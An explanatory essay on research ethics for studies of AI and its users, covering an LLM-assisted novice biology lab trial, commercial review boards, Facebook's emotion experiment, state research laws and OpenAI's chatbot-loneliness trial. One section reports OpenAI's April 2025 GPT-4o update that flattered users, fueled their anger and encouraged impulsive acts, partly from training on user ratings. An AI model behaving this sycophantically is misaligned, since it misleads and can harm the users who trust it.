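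From June to August 2025, a research organization called Active Site ran a study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to find out whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work. It is the largest public study of its kind in a working biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

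### The trial

Active Site recruited 153 adults in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no hands-on experience of laboratory biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to an internet-only group and 77 to a group that also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' filters for dangerous requests were off.

Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team chose low-hazard materials and told participants what to achieve but not how.

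Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent) finished the three core tasks. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. But Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without the models and 40 percent with them. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

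The group with models got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but only weak evidence that they made no difference.

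### Why the participants were human subjects

The trial's participants meet the definition of a human subject in several ways. The team interacted with them, for instance by surveying them about their effort and frustration. It also manipulated their surroundings by deciding who could use the models and by blocking email and messaging. Its main measure was whether each participant completed the core tasks.

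A drug trial is meant to study a drug, but the patients are still its subjects because the drug's effect shows up only in them. The same reasoning applies to the novices in this trial, even though Active Site wanted to learn about the models and its staff tested cells and DNA. Staff tested each sample to find out what the participant could do, much as an examiner marks an exam paper.

Kaushik and colleagues' argument for treating many crowdworkers as research staff doesn't apply here either. It relies on the fact that researchers sometimes do the same work themselves. An experienced biologist could not have replaced one of Active Site's participants, because the trial was meant to test how novices would perform.

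The trial was also research in the rule's sense, because it clearly sought generalizable knowledge. Hong and colleagues wanted to inform policy on AI and biological weapons, and they used their statistical model to predict results for people who had not taken part and tasks that nobody had tried.

A company that ran a similar experiment could more plausibly say it was testing a product. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has run its own novice trials and that the results contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety designation. If a company runs a trial only to decide how to release one model, the trial may fall outside the definition of research, even though it measures the novices in much the same way.

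### Whether the trial could have been exempt

If the trial had received federal money, the closest exemption would have been the one for benign behavioral interventions. The participants were adults who gave written consent, so the trial would have met the requirement for advance agreement, but most of the exemption's other requirements would have been hard to meet.

The rule doesn't specify how short an intervention must be to count as brief, but the trial's 39 four-hour sessions total 156 hours, nearly a month of full-time work, and participants attended 37 sessions on average.

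Laboratory work is not harmless in the way that a puzzle or an economic game is. Active Site kept the hazards low, for example by using human cells that had tested negative for pathogens, but all participants had to complete safety training before starting. The trial's main results also came from laboratory samples, a kind of data that the exemption does not allow.

A shorter study at a computer would be more likely to qualify as a brief and harmless intervention. Zhang and colleagues had novices answer biology questions on a screen, and half of their question sets allowed 90 minutes per task. A single task of that length would arguably qualify if the participant was an adult who agreed to it. But some participants worked through many tasks over two months, which an IRB probably would not consider brief.

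### Why a privately funded trial had a review

Hong and colleagues name three funders: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers; Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological threats; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. None of them is a federal agency, so the Common Rule probably did not apply. Active Site still had the trial reviewed by Advarra, a commercial IRB, which approved the plan and every later amendment. One amendment, on the second day, relaxed the requirement for moving on from the first task because so few participants had met it.

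Hong and colleagues don't say why they sought approval, but some reasons are likely. Many journals ask for evidence of ethical review, and an organization that puts beginners in a laboratory for eight weeks has good reason to want an outside check. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), who ran a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, give another reason in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recommend formal review even where the lack of federal funding makes it optional, because it helps establish that such research is legitimate.

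The trial raised issues for a review board besides laboratory safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people in a control group may use AI tools after hours, and that performance bonuses can tempt participants to break the rules. Active Site barred participants from studying the tasks outside the sessions, gave them its own devices and tracked their web and application use with software. These measures put participants under closer surveillance, but they seem to have worked, since only 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group later reported using AI, and only occasionally.

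Participants could leave without losing wages for the time they had spent, which is better protection than Anthropic gave its Mechanical Turk workers. But those who finished also got a bonus, and a bonus can keep people in a study they would rather quit. IRBs routinely judge whether such a payment is fair compensation or undue pressure.

### How commercial IRBs work

A commercial IRB reviews the ethics of studies for a fee. The organization that runs or sponsors a study normally pays, submits the study plan and consent forms, and receives an approval, a refusal or a list of required changes. If federal rules cover the study, the board must meet the same standards as a university's board. Most of the business comes from drug companies, but another commercial board helped approve OpenAI and MIT's trial of chatbot use and loneliness.

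The fullest public account of commercial IRBs is *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. It covers "independent" IRBs, GAO's term for a category that also includes some nonprofits. These boards can pay their members and often meet at least weekly, while university and hospital boards depend largely on volunteers with other jobs. Two independent boards told GAO that final approval took them about three weeks, while two institutional boards said about 18 weeks. The sample is tiny, but the difference helps explain why a small organization with a summer laboratory schedule might choose a commercial board.

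Independent boards made up about 2 percent of the US boards in GAO's count, but they reviewed 48 percent of the drug research GAO tracked in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012. Private equity firms bought many of these boards and merged them into larger companies. By 2021, Advarra and its main rival, WCG, reviewed about 92 percent of the drug research that went to independent boards.

A commercial IRB has an apparent conflict of interest because it needs to please the customers whose research it reviews. Most of the experts GAO interviewed were concerned that an emphasis on profit or speed might have made boards with private equity backing less attentive to harm. In an earlier undercover investigation, reported in 2009, GAO staff made up a medical device and contacted three independent boards. One of them approved a study of the device and later closed.

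The boards replied that they keep business separate from review. They told GAO that members may not own shares in the company, that people responsible for winning business may not sit on the board or attend its meetings, and that investors cannot see the studies under review. Universities also have a conflict of interest because they want the grants that research brings in, and some of their boards described similar barriers. But GAO relied on what 11 boards said about themselves, and some experts told it there was no good evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

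GAO directed its recommendations to the government. The United States had about 2,300 IRBs reviewing federally regulated research. OHRP aimed to carry out three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133. Neither agency had assessed how well IRB review protects people, partly because nobody has a validated way to measure it, and HHS agreed to look for one.

The Office of Senator Warren (2023) said that private equity's takeover of IRBs had worsened both conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. Warren was one of the three senators who had requested the audit. Her office's claim goes further than the audit, in which GAO reported harm from private equity as a concern of the people it interviewed and also recorded praise for the training and resources of these boards' staff.

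None of this shows that Advarra reviewed the Active Site trial badly. GAO's audit excluded research that isn't subject to the federal requirements, so it did not examine reviews like this one. OHRP's inspections don't normally cover such reviews either, so outsiders have little besides the board's reputation to judge them by.

### Who judged the risk of publishing

The Common Rule bars IRBs from weighing the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so even a very careful IRB would have left an important risk out of its decision. The rule's own example is an effect on public policy. The bar makes sense for ordinary social science, where it discourages boards from blocking a study because they dislike its political implications. It fits biosecurity poorly, because the worst outcome there may be that somebody uses the results to cause harm.

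An attacker could in principle learn from the Active Site trial's findings which steps novices find hard and where AI helps. Participants could also use their new skills to do harm after the trial. Both risks fall mainly on people outside the study, while the federal criteria concern risks to subjects. If Advarra applied those criteria in the usual way, it had little reason to weigh either risk.

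Active Site dealt with these risks by other means. It kept the tasks separate so that no participant carried out the whole process. A board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing the results, and authorized publication.

The advisory board filled a gap, but it was less independent than an IRB is supposed to be. Two of its ten members represented funders of the trial, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, but these two had a say in whether the results were published. AI developers have an interest in whether their products look dangerous. Federal rules bar IRB members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflicting interest, but those rules don't apply to this kind of advisory board. Active Site registered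 the trial's main outcome in advance, which made it harder to change the question afterwards but could not have forced anyone to publish an unwelcome result.

Zhang and colleagues also had to decide whether to publish, and their results were more alarming. They argued in an impact statement that hiding the evidence would hold back the development of safeguards, and they left out any operational detail that could help with misuse. They do not mention any outside body approving the decision to publish.

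### What other uplift studies say about review

The Los Alamos trial is the most straightforward comparison. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common procedure, half with ChatGPT and half with only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the other five, but the sample was far too small to settle anything. The laboratory's own human subjects board approved the study, and participants gave written consent. One would expect both at a national laboratory of the Department of Energy, which follows the Common Rule. The participants worked for the institution studying them, and employees may find it harder than strangers to say no.

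The ethics review of Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study is much less clear. They tested 57 novices and found that access to language models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. In an appendix headed "Ethics and Confidentiality", they acknowledge that the research involved human participants and say they told participants to keep personal details out of their notes and not to share the questions. They name no review board and mention no exemption, so readers can't tell whether anyone reviewed the study. Four authors list the University of Oxford or UC Berkeley as their affiliation, and universities often require review of their researchers' work regardless of who funds it.

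Most of the people who answered the written questions in that study were on-site staff paid $28 an hour, while participants who did the coding tasks got $50. The staff members' own scores were the data, so this was not simply paid work.

Hong and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, from OpenAI and the research institute RAND, as examples of earlier work on planning and finding information rather than practical laboratory skill. They do not discuss who reviewed either study. RAND called its project a red-team study, but that label gives little indication of whether it had human subjects. If researchers compare how well people plan with and without a model, those people are in much the same position as Active Site's novices.

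Uplift studies need not involve anything dangerous. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on software projects they already knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

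These are plainly findings about people, including how badly they judged their own speed. METR gave the developers a consent form, but the main text of the paper names no review board, which again leaves the question open. The developers were doing work they would have done anyway, so a board would probably have worried more about privacy than physical harm. METR recorded the developers' screens and published a table listing each developer's record of contributions with the name of the project. It rounded the figures to make individuals harder to identify, and withheld the project's name where the developer had not agreed to share it.

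## Facebook's emotion experiment and the line between product testing and research

Unlike the programmers in METR's trial, who had agreed to take part in an experiment, users of a large website may be in one without knowing it. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to see different versions of its product, then compares how they behave. Google once tested 41 shades of blue to see which got the most clicks, according to KevinMD (2014), a medical blog. Few people would want to require an ethics committee's approval for that. But companies can also test ways to change people's moods, and in 2014 Facebook published the results of such a test. The dispute that followed is still a good guide to how US law treats experiments on the users of a commercial product, including a chatbot.

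### The experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that users see when they open the site. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Kramer worked at Facebook, Hancock taught at Cornell University, and Guillory was Hancock's graduate student at the time. They wanted to know whether people pick up emotions from friends' posts without direct contact.

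Software counted a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and it identified negative posts in the same way. For some users, Facebook hid some of the positive posts in their feeds, and for others, some of the negative ones. Each time the feed loaded, each post of the relevant kind had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For comparison groups, Facebook hid a similar number of posts at random. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages.

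The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote, and about four more negative words in every ten thousand. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction by similar amounts. The largest standardized effect size was 0.02, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. Facebook could detect effects this small only because it analyzed more than three million posts.

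A tiny average effect doesn't show that the experiment was harmless to everyone. A user with depression might have reacted much more strongly than most, and the researchers did not look for such people. They also did not measure moods directly, and people may write more gloomily to match the tone around them without feeling worse.

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. That is hard to accept because the policy did not mention research at the time, let alone describe this experiment, its risks or any way to decline it. Facebook got permission to do "research" on users four months after the experiment, according to the headline of a Forbes story listed by The Laboratorium (2014), the blog of the law professor James Grimmelmann.

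### Why Cornell did not review it

PNAS expects its authors to follow the Common Rule, whoever funds their work. According to *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), the three authors told the journal that Cornell's IRB had no role because Facebook had conducted the experiment "for internal purposes". Cornell later confirmed this, but its public statement emphasized that Hancock had seen only results and never the underlying data. The IRB therefore concluded that Hancock was not "directly engaged in human research", according to the text reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*. In an exchange with a reporter, quoted by Retraction Watch, the paper's editor at PNAS, Susan Fiske, instead recalled the authors writing that Cornell had approved the project as work on a "pre-existing dataset".

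These explanations have different legal consequences. If Facebook ran the experiment only for internal purposes, it might not have been research, but that explanation fits poorly with a paper that offers experimental evidence on a general question in psychology. The dataset explanation would make sense if Cornell's researchers had joined after the experiment ended, but the paper credits all three authors with designing the research.

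Cornell's best argument was that its researchers were not "engaged" in human subjects research. Under OHRP guidance from 2008, an institution's duties depend on what its own staff do in a study, such as intervening with subjects or obtaining identifiable information about them. Cornell said its researchers had only held initial discussions, analyzed results and helped write the paper. By Cornell's account, Facebook did all the work that would have triggered review, and the Common Rule did not apply to Facebook.

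Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, calls this kind of arrangement "IRB laundering", where a regulated institution hands enough of the work to an unregulated one that neither has to obtain consent or review. Crowdwork studies can escape review in a similar way when one team collects the data and another studies the workers. Those teams may never have met, whereas Kramer, Guillory and Hancock planned the Facebook experiment and wrote the paper together.

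In its federalwide assurance at the time, Cornell promised to apply the Common Rule to all its human subjects research, regardless of who funded it, so Grimmelmann had grounds to complain to OHRP about a privately funded study. The assurance form that OHRP introduced in 2026 no longer includes this promise, so a university that repeated the arrangement today with a chatbot company's money would be bound mostly by its own policies.

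PNAS published its expression of concern in July 2014. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule and that the rule did not prevent the authors from using the company's data. He was still concerned that Facebook might not have followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper. Privacy regulators in Britain, Ireland and Canada also looked into the experiment, according to headlines that The Laboratorium collected.

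### The same manipulation as a feature test

Facebook could have hidden the same posts from the same people only to decide how its News Feed should rank emotional posts. It would have had a practical reason to do so, because it depends on people posting, and those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3 percent fewer words overall. That drop was much larger than any change in their use of emotional words.

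This version probably isn't research as the rule defines it. It is systematic, but its purpose is to improve one product, so the rule would not require consent or IRB review even if Facebook had federal money for the project.

The experiment, as published, counts as research under almost any definition because Kramer and colleagues set out to settle a scientific dispute about whether moods spread through social networks. They also describe it as one of the tests that Facebook continually runs on its ranking system, but that practical purpose does not stop it from being research.

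The users were also human subjects, because Facebook manipulated their environment and analyzed how they reacted. According to the paper, software counted the words in posts and no researcher read them. That protected the users' privacy but didn't change their status, because a person studied through an intervention is a human subject whether or not the information obtained is private.

Federal funding would then have brought the study under the rule. The exemption for benign behavioral interventions did not exist in 2012, and the study probably wouldn't qualify for it now, because users had agreed only to Facebook's general terms. AcaWiki's summary of Grimmelmann's *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* also notes that the experiment included minors, whom the exemption doesn't cover.

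An IRB might nonetheless have approved the experiment, as the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued in *How an IRB Could Have Legitimately Approved the Facebook Experiment*, a post listed on The Laboratorium. The board would have had to waive consent. It could reasonably have found that the risk was minimal, since Facebook already filtered every feed, and that asking first would have made the study impracticable, since people who know their feed is being filtered for cheerfulness may write differently. A careful board would probably have required Facebook to exclude minors and to tell people afterwards, and Facebook did neither.

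Users could not have told which version of the experiment they were in. Posts would disappear at the same rate and have the same effect in both, but only one version would count as research. According to KevinMD, this creates odd incentives, because a company that experiments on people's emotions for its own benefit and says nothing attracts less criticism than one that publishes. The penalty for publishing comes mainly from journals and public anger rather than the rule itself, but a company deciding whether to publish still has to consider it.

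### Grimmelmann, Meyer and the case for asking

Grimmelmann thinks the experiment was human subjects research and that Facebook needed consent and review. Grimmelmann says the same about OkCupid, a dating site that announced in July 2014 that it had told some pairs of users they were good matches when its algorithm predicted the opposite. "We aren't saying that companies shouldn't do experiments," Grimmelmann wrote in *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering* (2014), only that they must do them ethically. Academics running similar experiments would normally have to ask for consent, and it's hard to see why people deserve less protection because the experimenter works for a company.

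One objection is that the argument is far too broad. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* pointed out that websites rotate headlines to see which draws more readers, film studios survey audiences after playing on their emotions, and soft drink companies run taste tests. A law that required IRB review for all of these would be absurd.

But the definition of research already excludes most of those examples, because a site that wants to know which headline works best for one article isn't seeking generalizable knowledge. Techdirt also doubted that Facebook was seeking such knowledge, but the published paper is strong evidence that it was. The objection does expose a weakness in relying on the legal definition, which depends on an experiment's purpose, not its harm. Grimmelmann's interpretation would cover a mild experiment with a scientific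 aim but not a harmful one that a company ran purely for profit.

Meyer argues that if Facebook's ranking system makes people miserable, it affects everyone who uses it, including people outside the experiment, and nobody will find out unless Facebook compares it with something else. Meyer told Nautilus that Facebook changed how people communicate simply by launching, with unknown effects on their mental health, and nobody called for a federal investigation. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) calls the underlying mistake the A/B illusion. According to a passage by Meyer quoted in *Companies Are Running Experiments on Millions of Users Every Year*, people tend to assume that a practice works if a company applies it to everybody, even when nobody has compared it with an alternative. They then see the comparison as the dangerous part.

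*Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, a 2015 New York Times opinion piece by Meyer and Chabris, therefore described the anger at Facebook and OkCupid as misguided. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence that the illusion is real, finding that people can dislike an experiment even when they have no complaint about either of the things it compares.

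This seems right about many product tests. If a company is going to give everyone either A or B and doesn't know which is better, users lose nothing by being in a test. Requiring consent for tests but not for launches would encourage companies to launch without testing.

But the argument depends on A and B both being things the company might otherwise have done to everyone. OkCupid was presumably never going to tell all its badly matched users that they were good matches. It did so only for the experiment, so those users bore a burden they would otherwise have avoided. Facebook's experiment comes closer to meeting the condition, because its system already hid many posts and a future version might well have favored one emotion over another. Even so, Kramer and colleagues do not say that Facebook was about to remove up to 90 percent of the positive posts from anyone's feed.

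Meyer also assumes that the company wants to find harm so it can reduce it. A company can instead use what it learns to keep people on the site longer, regardless of how that affects them. The value of an experiment is no reason to hide it afterwards. Facebook could have told its users once the test was over, with little harm to the science.

### Review boards for consumer experiments

Calo (2013), also a law professor, proposed a compromise in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* nine months before the Facebook paper appeared. He observed that a professor must justify an experiment in advance even if it is meant to help the participants, while a company can use the same techniques on thousands of customers to profit at their expense. He also worried about what companies could do with the results. Banks had used software to process withdrawals in whatever order produced the most overdraft fees.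 With enough data, a seller of junk food could learn exactly when a particular dieter's willpower runs out.

Calo proposed that each company that studied its customers on a large scale set up a small internal review committee instead of using an ordinary IRB. Ordinary IRBs are often slow and were not built for businesses that have to move quickly and keep trade secrets. Before companies set up the committees, a federal agency or the industry would commission a short statement of principles modeled on the Belmont Report. Each committee would consist of employees from different fields, such as law and engineering. It would quickly review projects clearly meant to benefit customers and examine others more closely. Calo's example of a suspicious project is a study of how long filmgoers will sit through commercials before they demand a refund.

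This plan's main attraction is that it would sort experiments by what the company intends to do to its customers, regardless of whether the findings are generalizable. The committee would therefore examine the feature test and the published study in the same way. Calo also suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, might be more lenient with companies that have a strong and open process.

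Employees would be judging projects their employer makes money from, which is an obvious weakness. Calo admitted that companies would find plenty of ways to game the system, but thought routinely working through the ethics would still do some good. It might, although the employees most worried about an experiment may also be the easiest to overrule. A regulator would need to see the committee's decisions, including the projects it rejected, before giving a company credit for having one.

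Facebook announced an internal review process in October 2014, but no general requirement followed. Eight years after the controversy, The Hastings Center's *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent* reported that nobody had created standards or regulations to cover studies on social media.

### State laws that reach private research

Some states have their own research laws, which apply regardless of federal funding. Maryland's goes furthest toward closing the gap. Since October 2002, it has required "all research using a human subject" in the state to follow the federal regulations. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* (2025) includes this requirement, and Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 13-2002* lists it as current in 2026.

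Maryland's law uses the federal definitions of research and human subject, so it doesn't turn every A/B test into research. It also keeps the exemptions. The Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained in a letter to the governor that the bill would remove the limit based on funding but leave exempt research exempt. So an AI company in Maryland could run an exempt survey without an IRB, provided it had a reasonable process for deciding what is exempt.

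In September 2014, Grimmelmann, then at the University of Maryland, and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry complained to Maryland's attorney general, Doug Gansler, that Facebook and OkCupid were in "blatant violation" of this law, MediaPost reported. A Facebook lawyer had already answered them in a letter that repeatedly called the experiment "research". Grimmelmann treated this as a damaging admission, but Techdirt was right to reply that a company can call something research even if it doesn't meet the federal definition.

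Gansler said his office would review the allegations and wanted to meet the companies. Witte (2014) reported for the Associated Press that Facebook's spokesman said the company didn't believe the law applied. Gansler was noncommittal, and said in the longer version of the story, the Associated Press' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, that his office had so far only "gotten a letter from a professor". The complaint doesn't appear to have led to a lawsuit against either company, and it produced no ruling on whether the law covers online experiments.

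A future complaint would face the same uncertainties. Facebook is based in California, but its users live in every state. Rothstein (2018), in *Some Privacy Issues in Unregulated Research Using Mobile Devices*, asks whether the law of the researcher's state, the participant's state or the strictest state should govern such a study, but doesn't settle the question. The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful research but may not duplicate a federal investigation, or sue if a federal agency has decided that an investigation isn't warranted. It is unclear whether the bar on suing would apply if OHRP declined a case because it had no authority over a private company.

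If Maryland's law applies to an AI company, it matters most for experiments on users. The hypothetical trust experiment, in which a firm secretly varies a chatbot's refusals to learn how people respond in general, would need either the users' advance consent or a waiver of consent from an IRB. An uplift study in a Baltimore laboratory would need a full review unless it qualified for an exemption. Most rater work would be exempt or outside the definition of human subjects research. Red-teaming would raise the same argument over whether the data are about the workers, but under Maryland's law the answer would have legal consequences for a privately funded project.

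Maryland also requires IRBs to show their meeting minutes to anyone who asks, after removing confidential material. A company with its own IRB in the state might have to reveal more about its experiments than it would like.

New York's statute, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2441*, defines a human subject very differently. The term covers anyone whom research, "development, or related activity" may expose to injury, including psychological or social injury, if the activity departs from accepted methods of meeting the person's needs or adds to the ordinary risks of life. This definition fits distressing red-team work rather well. It depends on what might happen to the worker, so it doesn't matter whether the transcripts are about the worker or the model.

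But New York also defines human research as involving a physical or psychological intervention "upon the body", and the law's statement of purpose, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2440*, is mostly about medical research. A court would have to stretch those words to cover somebody typing insults to a chatbot, though they might more plausibly cover a psychological experiment on users. If the law did apply, the company would need each participant's written consent, according to *Informed Consent Requirements*, a summary on a health law website. Research that is subject to the federal rules and complies with them is exempt from New York's law, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2445*, so the law mainly affects privately funded projects.

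Virginia's law on human research resembles Maryland's more closely. It covers private organizations, defines research much as the federal rule does, and excludes research that would be exempt under that rule. It could apply to an uplift study or an experiment on users' psychology, but probably not to an ordinary product test. California's law matters most to the many AI companies based there, but it covers only medical experiments, mainly procedures on the body and the use of drugs or devices on people. It would not apply to red-teaming, rating or an experiment with a general-purpose chatbot, although a company testing a chatbot as a medical device should check whether it applies. There is no well-known case of a state enforcing any of these laws against a technology company.

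### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests done before the release, including an experiment on users.

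OpenAI usually ran a new model through automated tests, had experienced staff chat with it, and checked it for dangerous behavior. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

Those users seemed to like the update. The automated tests also looked good, but some of the expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and it decided to launch the update based on the positive results. It finished the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to reduce the damage, and began restoring the old version the next day. Around that time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

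OpenAI ran the A/B test to decide whether to release one update to one product. Like Facebook's hypothetical feature test, it was probably not research under either the Common Rule or Maryland's law.

If OpenAI had used the same two versions of the model to study whether flattery makes people in general more dependent on chatbots, it would have been doing human subjects research, though still without any federal duty to seek review. It could have looked for harm without doing research, by checking whether its own update encouraged reckless decisions.

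Meyer's argument holds up here in one respect. The A/B test exposed few users to the model and the full release exposed far more, so anyone who objected to the test had more reason to object to the release. But the test did not protect anybody. An A/B test reveals a harm only if somebody measures it, and OpenAI measured whether people liked the model, even though people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it suspects made the problem worse.

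A board of the kind Calo proposed might have asked what harm the test could detect. It's less certain that OpenAI would have listened, since it had already overruled experienced employees who had doubts. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good.

OpenAI also said it might sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which users volunteer to try a model before its release. That comes closer to consent than an ordinary A/B test, because volunteers know they are trying something unfinished. However, people who sign up to test software may not resemble the users a flattering chatbot is most likely to hurt. OpenAI still planned to run A/B tests and to improve them.

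## The OpenAI and MIT trial of chatbot use and loneliness

A month before OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, it published an experiment on chatbots and emotional health that it had run with the MIT Media Lab. The participants had agreed to take part, and an IRB had approved the experiment. For the same project, OpenAI also analyzed millions of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but it reported no IRB approval for that analysis.

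### The trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States through an online recruitment platform and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of these, 981 completed the study.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking to ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation. Participants either typed, spoke with a voice the researchers had instructed to be formal and efficient, or spoke with one instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". Some discussed a set personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal topic, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

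Questionnaires measured loneliness, how much participants socialized with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of the person's life.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialized slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the changes could have come from the chatbot, the holidays or something else. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice mode were a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, though these advantages faded with heavy use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who conversed freely.

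Heavier users did worse on all four measures, but the differences were small. An increase of one standard deviation in daily use was associated with about 0.03 points more loneliness on a four-point scale and 0.10 points more dependence on a five-point scale. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, and people who socialized less at the start tended to use the chatbot more, so heavy use may be a sign of isolation as much as a cause of it.

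The comparison between voice and text has problems too. Voice users spent longer with ChatGPT, probably because of the voice, so adjusting for time removes part of the effect the trial was meant to measure. About three in five people who enrolled are also missing from the results. If people upset by the chatbot were more likely to quit, the results understate the harm. The trial is decent evidence that a few minutes a day in one format or another makes little difference to most people over a month, but weak evidence about whether heavy use makes people lonely.

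### Approval, consent and personal details

The participants were clearly human subjects, because the researchers assigned them a type of chatbot and then asked them how they felt. Federal funding would have brought the trial under the Common Rule, but neither team's acknowledgments name a federal funder. The exemption for benign behavioral interventions would have fit the trial poorly anyway. Four weeks of chatting may not count as brief, even with chats of five minutes, and the researchers could not easily rule out lasting harm in advance because they were testing whether chatbots foster dependence.

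OpenAI and MIT jointly obtained approval from WCG, a commercial IRB and Advarra's main rival. Participants explicitly agreed to let the researchers collect their conversations and analyze data about them as individuals. The consent form and every survey listed sources of mental health support, and the researchers watched for extreme use but found none. They paid participants $100 for completing the study, which raises the same concern as Active Site's bonus for finishing its laboratory trial.

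When a conversation accidentally included personal details, OpenAI's researchers removed them from the text and audio before sending the data to MIT. This precaution was sensible but had limits. Another *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of chat histories that users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan consented to share with researchers, warns that people describe their workplaces, relatives and life events, and that no automatic method reliably removes these details. A recorded voice can also be recognizable by itself.

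### OpenAI's analysis of real conversations

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial alongside an analysis of how people use ChatGPT in ordinary life. OpenAI studied a random sample of people who used the spoken version, and "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Software ran about 36 million checks on more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as a user seeking emotional support or ChatGPT calling someone "honey". Most users showed few of these signs, while a small group showed them in a large share of their conversations. OpenAI also showed users a short optional survey, with statements such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend", and got 4,076 responses.

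No one at OpenAI or MIT read these conversations for the study. The software kept only labels, such as whether a conversation showed signs of loneliness. OpenAI attached the labels to internal user identifiers so it could follow heavy users for three months and compare their conversations with their survey answers. OpenAI staff did the analysis, and MIT researchers advised on the survey questions.

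Phang and colleagues write that the work followed OpenAI's policy on user data. They don't describe asking users for specific consent to the conversation analysis, and they report IRB approval only for the trial. University researchers usually ask for consent to study this kind of data. For *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), 36 students volunteered their complete ChatGPT histories, and the university's IRB required informed consent and required that identities be removed before any researcher saw the data.

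The survey and the conversation analysis fall under different parts of the definition of a human subject. Sending someone a questionnaire is interaction, so the people who answered were human subjects, like the trial's participants. In the conversation analysis, OpenAI neither changed what users saw nor asked them anything, so their status as human subjects depends on whether the company used or generated identifiable private information.

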